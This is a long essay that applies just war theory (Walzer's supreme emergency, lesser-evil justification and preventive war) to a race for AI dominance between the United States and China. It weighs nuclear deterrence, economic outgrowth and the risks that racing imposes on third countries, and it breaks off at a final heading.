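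Still, endangering people is different from attacking them. A state that raced carefully might pass the test that just war theory applies to bombing an arms depot when people live nearby, without claiming the supreme emergency exemption. A state that skipped safety work would need a much stronger excuse, and one that killed a rival's civilians would need the exemption. A government therefore has to prove an emergency only if it races recklessly or uses violence.

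### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

The danger must also be grave enough, which for Walzer means something like massacre or enslavement. A rival could hardly do either to the United States while American submarines could still destroy the rival's cities. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how AI might remove that protection. An attacker could destroy every weapon in a first strike, disable the networks through which leaders order retaliation, or build missile defences that stop any surviving missiles.

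Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that a disarming strike on a nuclear rival could become realistic by the mid-2030s. He thinks such a strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, lasers can find stationary ones down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The same satellites could locate missile trucks, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the surviving missiles. Pimpale expects that if AI did most of the engineering, the cost of this hardware would fall about tenfold for the leading country but not for its rival.

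Pimpale's own figures make the forecast look optimistic. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. He reverses this by supposing a $100,000 interceptor, which is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI made research and administration free, the companies would still spend roughly a third to a half of what they do now. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths, and production includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence work, where paperwork and security clearances add to costs. He says the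 forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, but on these figures it might.

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that either present AI systems or superintelligence would be enough for a disarming nuclear strike. Such a strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, against an opponent who keeps changing its defenses. The defender can build decoys, choose routes at random, and keep launch systems off any network. It could move submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy navy could not reach them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that agents had already smuggled into a port. Many of these measures need no advanced AI.

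Even an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers would destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time, if the chances are independent. At 99.9 per cent each, the figure is 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. In reality the chances would not be independent. One breakthrough might expose every launcher, or one good decoy might hide them all, and the attacker could not find out which without starting a nuclear war.

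Disabling the chain of command is no more certain to work. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, British submarines carry sealed instructions in case London is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

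An attacker may not need to destroy the entire arsenal, though. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, and a reckless leader might accept the smaller loss. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the attacker. They may be right about the damage, but a frightened leader may not reason as they expect.

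The technical dispute is largely about how quickly AI would bring advances. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, and submarines built to serve for decades would face detectors that would otherwise have arrived well after the submarines' planned retirement. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such a fast takeoff could change their conclusion. If one state's AI improved faster than others could add decoys and disperse their weapons, an attack might work for a time. Other states might not notice the danger if the advance lay in analysing data the attacker already collected, whereas satellites and underwater drones take years to build and other countries can observe the buildup.

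Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks that AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites his view of AI as a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving sensors than at seeing through deception. Geist also argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, though Winter-Levy is not sure. The physical obstacles make a successful strike on a well-prepared nuclear power unlikely, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability if decades of weapons research happen in a few years.

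### Cyberattack and new weapons

A rival might try to get around nuclear deterrence by using AI-driven hacking to shut down power stations, banks and hospitals until the victim gave in. Fearon replies that nuclear states already hold one another's populations hostage, and that a new way of hurting civilians would add to this threat, not end it. A government facing ruin could still threaten nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy calls the record of coercing nuclear-armed states through sanctions and cyber operations "extremely mixed". Fearon concedes that an AI could greatly strengthen an ordinary invasion, at least for a while, if it cleared its owner's networks of intruders while blinding the enemy's forces.

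A rival's lead in AI matters most to countries without nuclear weapons. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. Taiwan therefore has a better claim to face a supreme emergency than the United States does. The United States could act on Taiwan's behalf, since for Walzer a threat to one nation can be enough. But it would have to show that Taiwan's survival depends on winning a race to superintelligence rather than on missiles and mines, which Taiwan could have sooner.

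Fearon worries more about individuals and terrorist groups using engineered diseases than about governments, which can deter one another and have to protect their own people from infection. An American victory over China would not remove that threat, and the two countries might both want to contain it.

One can always imagine a stranger weapon, such as an AI that could brainwash generals or persuade a whole population to surrender. Fearon points out that imagining such powers undermines the case for racing, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust their own government with them either.

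### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without fighting. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Once AI can do all mental and physical work, Davidson expects larger economies to grow faster than smaller ones, because output could then buy more workers, who produce more output. He models an economy as

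Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

In a hypothetical case, two blocs that do not trade start with outputs of 60 and 40. By the time the larger bloc's output has doubled to 120, the smaller bloc's has reached 60. When the larger bloc's output has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller bloc's is 100. The larger bloc has to grow about 200-fold before it produces 99 per cent of total output, and by then the smaller bloc's output has nearly tripled. If output decides who rules, people in the losing bloc could therefore be much richer than before and still powerless.

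Davidson finds that the leader must start with more than half of world output, since otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he thinks a comparable rise would take America to about 70 per cent. (The figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Output would eventually have to double every couple of years, compared with roughly every 30 years recently. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed growth up significantly.

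Davidson takes most seriously the objection that countries that are behind can copy the leader. DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by imitating American training methods, and China and Japan both grew quickly in the last century by adopting technology invented elsewhere. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would probably sell their AI services abroad, and much of the new machinery would be built there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a bloc of allies might restrict such sales to authoritarian countries, as they already do with chips, or that a small group might restrict them after a coup.

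He adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have an enormous lead in resources even after others had caught up in technology. He says it is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take 90 per cent of the solar system.

Even outgrowing the rest of the world economically would not give a leading nation control over a nuclear state. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet cannot make Kim Jong Un do anything he strongly resists. Such growth would amount to a decisive strategic advantage only if the leading nation could also overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by spending its wealth on the defences Pimpale describes.

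### From dominance to enslavement

A state could lead in AI without being dominant, and it could be dominant without massacring or enslaving anyone. Walzer treats life under a puppet government as ordinary defeat. If China used its dominance to take Taiwan, dictate the terms of trade and close every foreign AI laboratory, it would do serious wrongs, but most of them would fall short of his threshold for a supreme emergency. Beijing might want more than that, but a lead in AI would not prove it.

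The best argument that a rival's dominance would meet the threshold is that it might be permanent. Anthropic worries that AI could free authoritarian rulers from needing human enforcers. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but machines might always follow the order. If the same regime also held most of the world's resources, no outside power could rescue its subjects. Primoratz leaves enslavement out of his narrower exemption because the enslaved may one day be free, and that reason would then no longer apply. So AI-enforced rule over a conquered people could be as grave as anything Walzer had in mind. But for that to happen to Americans, the rival would have to win the race, overcome the American nuclear deterrent and choose to govern them in this way.

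A country whose nuclear weapons no longer worked would be open to blackmail, so it would more easily meet the lower standard that Walzer applies to nuclear deterrence. But that standard permits only threats. It might cover building AI for defence, but not reckless development, which endangers people from the start.

### Is the danger imminent?

The United States is ahead, measured by released models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind.

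Two months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, in one public ranking. But by late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. A gap that can seem to close in July and reopen by November is a poor basis for declaring an emergency, and China was never clearly ahead in this record.

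The pace of progress is more worrying than the gap, because a lead can grow in ability while staying the same in months. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step. Progress appears to have accelerated further. Since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points, which implies a pace of about 24 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lead amounts to 14 points, compared with about eight on the longer trend.

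Walzer requires the danger to be imminent because waiting usually gives leaders better information and more options. People who want to act early can reply that, with AI that improves itself, waiting might deprive leaders of both. AI already speeds up the building of its successors, and a decisive advance could happen inside a data centre, with no army gathering at a border. Pimpale argues that once the leading nation has trained sufficiently capable systems, it is too late to sabotage its laboratories. On this view, the deadline for acting is the last moment when anyone can still prevent the harm, even if the harm is years away.

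But the doctor knows that the patient has swallowed poison, whereas a government that invokes an unrecoverable lead is guessing at several things at once. Suppose it puts the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30 per cent, of China then being first at 25 per cent, of China being able to disarm the United States at 20 per cent, and of China going on to enslave or destroy the country at 30 per cent. If each figure assumes the steps before it, the combined chance is a little under half of one per cent. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks superintelligence could easily defeat deterrence will get a much higher result. Still, Churchill's government could see that France had fallen, and did not have to estimate whether Germany had an army or wished to use it.

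Under the early-action argument, it is also hard to tell when an emergency would be over. If a hidden breakthrough is always possible, neither a quiet year nor an American lead is reassuring. Proponents could make the argument more disciplined by naming the signs of an emergency in advance, such as a steadily widening gap on several independent tests, or a rival launching the satellites and interceptors that a disarming strike would need. Some breakthroughs would give no such sign, but a government that acted without one would be acting on a forecast.

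China could use the same forecast with more reason, because it is behind. If a lead of several months may become unrecoverable without warning, China is already facing the emergency that the United States fears. Pruet and colleagues reach a similar result in a simple model of two rivals, where the weaker side has little to gain from attacking if AI improves gradually but a strong incentive to strike first if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. An American official who accepts the unrecoverable lead as grounds for bombing Chinese data centres would have to accept that China has at least as good a case for bombing American ones.

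## Lesser-evil justification: how much good must outweigh a wrong

A government that cannot show a supreme emergency may still have a lesser-evil argument for racing. This kind of argument does not require the danger to be imminent, and it can cover wrongs far smaller than bombing a city. How much harm the act must prevent depends on how stringent the infringed rights are, as Gordon-Solmon and Pummer explain in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (2022). In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a passer-by can switch it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one trapped workman. Most philosophers who reject simple cost-benefit counting still think she may switch it. In the argument for racing, the five correspond to the people a rival would dominate, and the workman corresponds to everyone a hurried AI programme might kill.

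### Two ways to justify harm

*Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) contrasts two rescues. In one, a man kills a villain because that is the only way to save the villain's victim. In the other, he rushes to catch an infant at the edge of a precipice and knocks down a bystander, bruising his ribs. Both acts are justified, but the villain is liable to harm, meaning that he lost his right against it by attacking, and the rescuer owes him nothing. The bystander did nothing to lose his rights, so the rescuer owes him an apology or compensation for infringing them, even though he had a good reason.

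Numbers also matter differently in the two justifications. If fifty villains attack one victim, each of them is liable, and the defender need not add up their deaths. In a lesser-evil justification, he must add up the harm to everyone, although harm to liable people counts for less. Jeff McMahan, whose book *Killing in War* (2009) shaped much of this debate, imagines 500 soldiers guarding ten innocent prisoners. Killing all 500 to free the ten seems wrong. McMahan thinks this is because each guard bears too small a share of the wrong to be liable to death. Rodin thinks each guard is liable, but that 500 deaths are the greater evil.

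Liability can justify harming only people who bear some responsibility for a threat. Even a small chance of death can make an attacker liable. Rodin argues that a man may kill someone who is forcing him to play Russian roulette, even if only one of ten chambers is loaded. A government that put the chance of Chinese domination at 10 per cent might reason the same way about the officials planning it. But an AI system that escaped control could also kill a nurse in Wuhan or a farmer in Brazil, neither of whom is responsible for the threat. McMahan (2018) holds that someone who kills an innocent person with neither a liability nor a lesser-evil justification has not met the burden of justifying the killing. Only a lesser-evil justification could therefore support imposing the risk of racing on the nurse and the farmer.

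A lesser-evil justification requires more than counting the harms on each side. Rodin notes that one may burn an acre of someone's land to stop a wildfire from taking five acres, but may not kill one innocent person to save five. In 1884 an English court rejected the plea of two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, though all of them would probably have died otherwise. Most people weigh harm they inflict more heavily than harm they fail to prevent, and intended harm more heavily than side effects. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, a reply to the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, applies these distinctions to governments. It argues that even if executions deterred murders, a state's failure to deter a murder would not be morally equivalent to killing someone on purpose.

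The LessWrong essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* disputes that doing harm is much worse than allowing it. If the difference were so important, we would expect victims to care about it, but a dead man has lost as much either way. This is a good reason not to give inflicted harm much extra weight, but it does not show that the extra weight should be zero. The workman on the sidetrack has a complaint against the passer-by who diverts the trolley towards him, and the five would have had no such complaint if she had walked on.

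A benefit cannot help justify a harm if it would come from that same harm. Rodin imagines a surgeon speeding through town to get home on time, who reasons that if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the organs to save a patient. The possible rescue cannot offset the danger of his driving. Likewise, a government racing for AI dominance could not count in its favour the possibility that a near-disaster would frighten the world into regulating AI.

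### Where the threshold lies

The legal philosopher Michael Moore gave threshold deontology its best-known statement in a 1989 article on torture. According to *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000), Moore holds that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to save enough people. Moore gives more weight to averting horrors than to making comfortable people better off. On that view, the prospect of preventing tyranny does more to excuse a dangerous AI race than the prospect of wealth and new medicines.

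Larry Alexander objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. Why should torture become permissible at a thousand lives saved, rather than 900 or 2,000? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, which Alexander wrote with Moore, raises another problem. Suppose the threshold is a thousand and 999 people are in danger. A rescuer could push one more person into danger and would then be permitted to kill an innocent person to save all thousand. A rule that rewards making a crisis worse is flawed. A state does much the same thing as this rescuer if it speeds up a race and then cites the race's speed to justify harsher measures.

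Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, explains why the number is so hard to find. In his example, terrorists threaten to kill a hostage unless you murder someone, and the number of hostages then rises one by one to 400. A believer in thresholds has to say that the murder becomes right at some point in the series. Ellis compares this with breaking the speed limit to get a heart patient to hospital. People disagree about when that is acceptable, but speed limits exist to protect life, so the reasons for and against speeding both concern protecting life. The wrongness of murder, however, is supposed not to depend on its results, so there seems to be no way to weigh it against them. The usual reply is that a wise person would use judgement, but Ellis dismisses this as bluff because nobody explains what the judgement would be about.

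In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) replies that duties are weighed against each other below the threshold as well as above it. If the duty not to kill defeats the duty to save two people, it does so because it is more stringent, and a duty to save thousands can defeat it by being more stringent still. This answers the charge that thresholds are foreign to the theory. It is a weaker reply to Ellis, who would ask what measure of stringency applies to both duties.

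Gordon-Solmon and Pummer offer a better reply, though they are answering a different philosopher, Helen Frowe. She argues that anyone with a lesser-evil justification must nearly always act on it, so the passer-by must switch the trolley. They reply that reasons can be roughly balanced. Someone torn between careers in law and philosophy is still torn if the law firm adds a little to the salary, and in the same way, saving a sixth person need not settle whether to switch the trolley. As an illustration, they suggest that the passer-by may kill the workman as a side effect to save three people, but must do so only to save more than 15. She may kill him as a means, by pushing him in front of the trolley, only if this saves at least 100, and must do so only to save more than 500. Killing is therefore optional across a range of numbers between those where it is forbidden and those where it is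 required. The edges of this range are hard to place, which matters little in a choice between one life and a million but a good deal in a race to superintelligence, where the good and harm at stake are close and most of the figures are guesses.

The answer to this dispute also determines whether a state with a sound lesser-evil case for racing must race or merely may. Frowe's view would leave it almost no freedom to decline, while Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's would permit it to refuse to risk other people's lives.

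### Weighing a race

A threshold may also rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, citing Amartya Sen, that this sliding version may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. So one can write the test as an inequality. Racing passes only if

(fall in the chance of being dominated) × D ≥ k × (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × C,

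where D is how bad it would be for the rival to dominate, C is how bad the catastrophe would be, and k is the extra weight on harm one inflicts. An absolutist would reject the whole exercise, since no finite k represents a flat prohibition.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose racing cuts the chance of domination from 10 to 6 per cent and raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 to 5 per cent, and that k is 3, as in the illustration of killing as a side effect. The left side is 0.04 × D and the right side is 3 × 0.03 × C, or 0.09 × C. Racing passes only if D is at least 2.25 times C. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

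| Change to the example | D must be at least |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.25 × C |
| k is 1 (no extra weight) | 0.75 × C |
| k is 10 | 7.5 × C |
| Racing cuts the chance of domination only to 8% | 4.5 × C |
| Racing cuts the chance of domination to 2% | about 1.1 × C |
| Racing raises the chance of catastrophe only to 3% | 0.75 × C |
| Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 8% | 4.5 × C |

Only the changes in the two chances matter, not their starting levels. An official who says that China has an even chance of dominating the world has not yet given a reason to race, because racing might lower that chance by 30 percentage points or by one.

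The result also depends heavily on what the catastrophe is. If it would kill a million people, the permanent subjection of whole nations could easily be 2.25 times as bad. If it would kill everyone, domination would have to be more than twice as bad as human extinction to justify racing. Some people do think permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, but few would risk other people's lives on that belief. Someone who accepts the other figures but thinks domination is half as bad as extinction could allow racing to add at most two-thirds of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

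A harmful option must also be justified against less harmful options, not only against doing nothing. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, starts from the common view that a defender must use the least harmful means that will work. But some means are more likely to work than others. If disarming an attacker would break her rib and succeed half the time, and shooting her dead would succeed nine times in ten, the defender must ask whether 40 percentage points of extra safety justify killing her rather than breaking her rib. Lazar compares every option with every less harmful one in this way. In one of his examples, the first option inflicts 10 units of risked harm and averts 10, while the second inflicts 15 and averts 14, where the units already include moral weights such as k. The second option fails because it inflicts five more units of harm than the first but averts only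 four more.

Suppose the example also includes a slower race, with more testing, which cuts the chance of domination to 7 per cent and raises the chance of catastrophe only to 3 per cent. Suppose too that D is three times C. Compared with doing nothing, the full race passes the test, because its benefit is 0.12 × C and its harm weighs 0.09 × C. Compared with the slower race, it fails. It reduces the chance of domination by one more point, worth 0.03 × C, but adds two more points of catastrophe, which weigh 0.06 × C. It would keep failing until D reached six times C. A defender of cutting safety work therefore has to show what the last and most reckless part of the race adds, not just how bad Chinese domination would be.

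The example so far leaves out any harm from the racer's own victory. A state that wins a decisive strategic advantage may use it to dominate others, and that harm belongs on the right-hand side, multiplied by k, because the racer would be inflicting it. If racing raises the chance of this by one percentage point, and living under the racer would be as bad as living under the rival, the test becomes 0.04 × D ≥ 0.09 × C + 0.03 × D, so D must be at least nine times C. If racing raises the chance by two points, the last term becomes 0.06 × D, which exceeds the left side however large D is. The risk of domination then counts against racing, because the racer would create more of it, by weight, than it removes.

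An American will reply that life would be far better under the United States than under the Chinese Communist Party. That may be true, and it helps the case. If American domination were only half as bad as Chinese domination, a rise of two points would again require D to be nine times C. But the reply assumes that a future American government with no rival to check it would behave like the present one.

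### When nobody knows the numbers

Nobody has the reliable averages for each change in risk that a government would need to act on the inequality. Suppose racing could lower the chance of domination by anything from one to eight percentage points, and raise the chance of catastrophe by anything from half a point to eight. With k at 3, the required ratio of D to C then runs from about 0.2 to 24. An honest official could conclude from these ranges that racing is justified or that it isn't, and a dishonest one could easily choose inputs that give the answer they want. Even the direction of the first change is uncertain, because racing might provoke the rival into trying harder. If racing raised the chance of domination, there would be no benefit to weigh against the added risk of catastrophe.

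One cautious rule would let a government race only if the case for racing held across the whole plausible range. Supporters of racing can object that restraint is also a gamble, so the same rule would forbid restraint. Giving extra weight to inflicted harm provides some reason to treat the two gambles differently, since those who propose to endanger strangers ought to carry the burden of proof. Anyone who sets k at 1 gives inflicted harm no extra weight and so lacks this reason.

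Rodin gives three reasons why self-defence is morally risky even for decent people: they act in haste, their own interests are at stake, and they seldom know enough. All three apply to a government in a race. He thinks such doubts can be a reason to suffer a repairable harm and seek redress later. But a murder victim cannot seek redress, and supporters of racing can fairly add that a conqueror who could never be dislodged would not hear claims for it.

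Lazar would judge the choice by what a reasonable agent could conclude from the available evidence, so a government that raced on good evidence and turned out to be mistaken need not have acted wrongly. Who examines the evidence therefore matters a great deal. In *The Lesser Evil* (2004), Michael Ignatieff, then director of Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights, argued that democracies fighting terrorism may sometimes have to curtail rights, but only under safeguards. According to The New York Review of Books, these safeguards require the government to prove its case in adversarial review by the legislature, the courts and a free press, with a "conservative bias" against infringing established standards. According to the Gifford Lectures' summary of the book, violence must also remain a last resort.

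Applied to AI, such review would force officials to state their assumptions and let hostile experts challenge them, but it wouldn't guarantee good judgement. Ignatieff himself, as the Claremont Review of Books recalls, publicly supported the invasion of Iraq because he feared what Saddam Hussein might do with weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards also mainly protect people who can use them, such as the Ohio voters to whom a senator answers. No one involved in the review would answer to voters in Kenya.

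### People who never joined the race

About 96 per cent of people live outside the United States, and nearly four in five live outside both the United States and China. If the catastrophe in the example would kill everyone, a rise of three percentage points in its probability adds 240 million expected deaths, nearly 190 million of them in third countries.

The benefit those people get in return depends on where they live. Taiwan and Japan might gain a good deal from an American victory. A Kenyan gains only if China would have dominated her country and the United States would not. Suppose racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by four percentage points but raises the chance of American domination by three. Her chance of living under foreign domination then falls by one point, while her chance of dying in a catastrophe rises by three.

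Governments do impose deadly risks on people for the general good. Rodin's example is a planner who builds a road knowing that some drivers will die on it. Apart from the planner's innocent intention, he gives several reasons why this is acceptable. The building work does not itself kill anyone. Drivers choose to use the road, they share in its benefits, and in a democracy they have some say in how safe it is. Little of this applies to a Kenyan put at risk by a race to superintelligence. She cannot opt out of the risk and has no vote on how the race is run, though she may get some of the medicines that result. Her position is closer to that of civilians near a bombing target, and Rodin thinks that armies have long been far too ready to kill such people as a side effect.

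Counting the risk to American voters at face value, because they have more of a say, barely changes the result. If k is 1 for the 4 per cent of people who are American and 3 for everyone else, the average k is still about 2.9.

Demanding consent from everyone would go too far. Poor countries never agreed to rich countries burning coal, and a universal veto would have stopped most large technologies. This is a reason to treat the lack of consent as part of k rather than as an absolute bar. But it should weigh heavily when the possible harm is death on a vast scale and the people at risk could have been consulted but were not.

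### What the racer would owe

On Rodin's account, a right that someone justifiably infringes becomes a claim to compensation, so the owner of the burnt acre is owed payment for it. Someone who has been killed can't be compensated, and Rodin thinks this partly explains why almost nothing justifies killing an innocent person on purpose. A government that gambled with human extinction could not promise to compensate its victims. Even setting up a fund in advance would be hopeless, because at a modest million dollars a life, the 240 million expected deaths in the example come to $240 trillion, roughly twice what the world produces in a year.

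A racing state could meet its smaller obligations to other countries by sharing its safety research, paying for their defences against misused AI, giving them a say over how much risk is acceptable, and promising them part of the gains. This would bring those countries closer to the position of the drivers on Rodin's road, although it would not amount to their consent.

A nation that races to AI dominance may owe something to the people it endangered even if nobody died. A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger has wronged him even if the gun does not fire. If he had a good enough reason, he need not carry the guilt that Walzer assigns to leaders with dirty hands, but he still owes his neighbour an explanation and an apology.

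## Preventive war: acting before a rival grows too strong

An official who cannot show a supreme emergency, and who has no reliable figures for weighing a lesser evil, may still argue from the balance of power. On this argument, it is better to fight a rival now, while it is manageable, because in ten years it may be too strong to resist. A war fought for this reason is preventive. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is a first strike on an enemy that is about to attack. Bombing enemy aircraft while their crews are fuelling them for a raid is pre-emptive, but bombing the factory because it may one day build better aircraft is preventive. Most writers on the ethics of war accept some pre-emption and reject prevention, so governments that start preventive wars tend to call them pre-emptive.

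### How close must an attack be?

The usual legal test for pre-emption comes from a British raid on a steamboat, the *Caroline*, in 1837. On the night of 29 December a British force crossed the Niagara River into New York and seized the boat, which was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. The raiders set it alight and sent it drifting towards the falls, and at least one American died. Britain pleaded self-defence. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain would have to show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. A year later the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test but insisted that the raid had passed it. He also regretted that Britain had not apologised sooner, and the two governments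 took the dispute no further.

Walzer discusses the case in the chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* on anticipations, and thinks Webster asked too much. Read literally, the test would let a state do little more than parry a blow it can already see coming. Walzer would allow a first strike when three conditions hold together:

- the enemy shows a manifest intent to injure;
- it is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger;
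- waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In the preceding weeks Egypt had expelled United Nations peacekeepers, massed troops in the Sinai desert and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the war. He defends the Israeli strike anyway, partly because Israel relied on reservists and could not keep them away from their jobs for long, whereas Egypt could leave its army in place. The example is less clear than his argument requires. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployments did not prove an attack was coming.

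A rival's AI programme does not meet these conditions well. Wanting the best AI is not an intent to injure. Preparation is hard to recognise, because a training run looks much the same from outside whether the model will be used to write software or plan an invasion. The danger of waiting, which supporters of racing stress, may be real, but a state that can point only to that danger is contemplating preventive war.

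### Just fear

In the 1625 version of his essay "Of Empire", Francis Bacon advised kings to make sure that no neighbour outgrew them, whether by taking territory, by "embracing of trade" or by moving closer. He wrote that a "just fear of an imminent danger" was a lawful cause of war, even if nobody had struck a blow. The word "imminent" adds little restriction here, since a neighbour's growing trade poses no immediate threat.

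Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, took the opposite view in *On the Law of War and Peace*, published the same year. He denied that fear of a neighbour's power is a just cause of war. He held that a state must be as certain as moral questions allow that its neighbour both can and intends to attack. If its fears are vaguer, it should take harmless precautions and trust in Providence, because human life never offers complete security.

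The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that a state's growth alone gives its neighbours no right to attack, but if the state has also shown injustice, greed or a desire to rule others, they may demand guarantees and fight if it refuses. For Vattel, the right to act early increases with both the probability and size of the evil. This is close to modern expected-value reasoning and has the same weakness, because a small chance of an enormous evil could justify almost any war. He also thought that states rarely become much more powerful without giving others cause for complaint, so his extra condition rules out fewer wars than it seems to.

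Walzer finds that the case for preventive war rests on the claims that the balance of power protects everyone's liberty and that fighting early to preserve it requires less sacrifice than fighting late. He replies that power shifts constantly, so states that accepted both claims would fight often and achieve little. He also thinks that resisting people who mean to harm you is morally different from killing people because their country has prospered. He agrees with Grotius on this point, although he would let a state strike earlier than Webster would.

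### Calls for war on the Soviet Union

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some prominent people wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In April 1948 Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany, and raze their cities if they refused.

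Calls for preventive war continued after the first Soviet test in August 1949, since the Soviet arsenal was still tiny. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly proposed a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. President Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His advisers had already rejected preventive war that spring in NSC-68, their main paper on Cold War strategy, partly because Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and partly because it probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

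The British philosopher Bertrand Russell later became a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, but from 1945 he wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into an international authority that would control atomic weapons. He accepted that this might require a threat of war. In a letter of May 1948 he predicted that in a war the Soviets would overrun western Europe and send its educated people to labour camps, but wrote that war would still be worthwhile. Speaking at Westminster School that November, he described three possibilities: a war before the Soviets had the bomb, which the West would win fairly quickly; a war afterwards, which the West would win after frightful carnage; and submission.

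Newspapers reported that Russell had called for an atomic war. He denied for years that he had ever favoured preventive war, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview with John Freeman. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that you can't threaten "unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". As his defenders point out, he proposed an ultimatum, not a surprise attack, and an ultimatum gives the other side a chance to avoid war. But the 1948 letter shows that he would have accepted war if the Russians refused.

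The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons, and the West neither fought it directly nor submitted, an outcome that Russell's three possibilities left out. One lucky outcome does not prove that the danger was small, and the two sides came close to war more than once. But even Russell, an exceptionally clear thinker, mistook the three futures he could imagine for the only ones possible. An argument that a country must either win the AI race or be dominated could contain the same mistake.

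### A right for every frightened state

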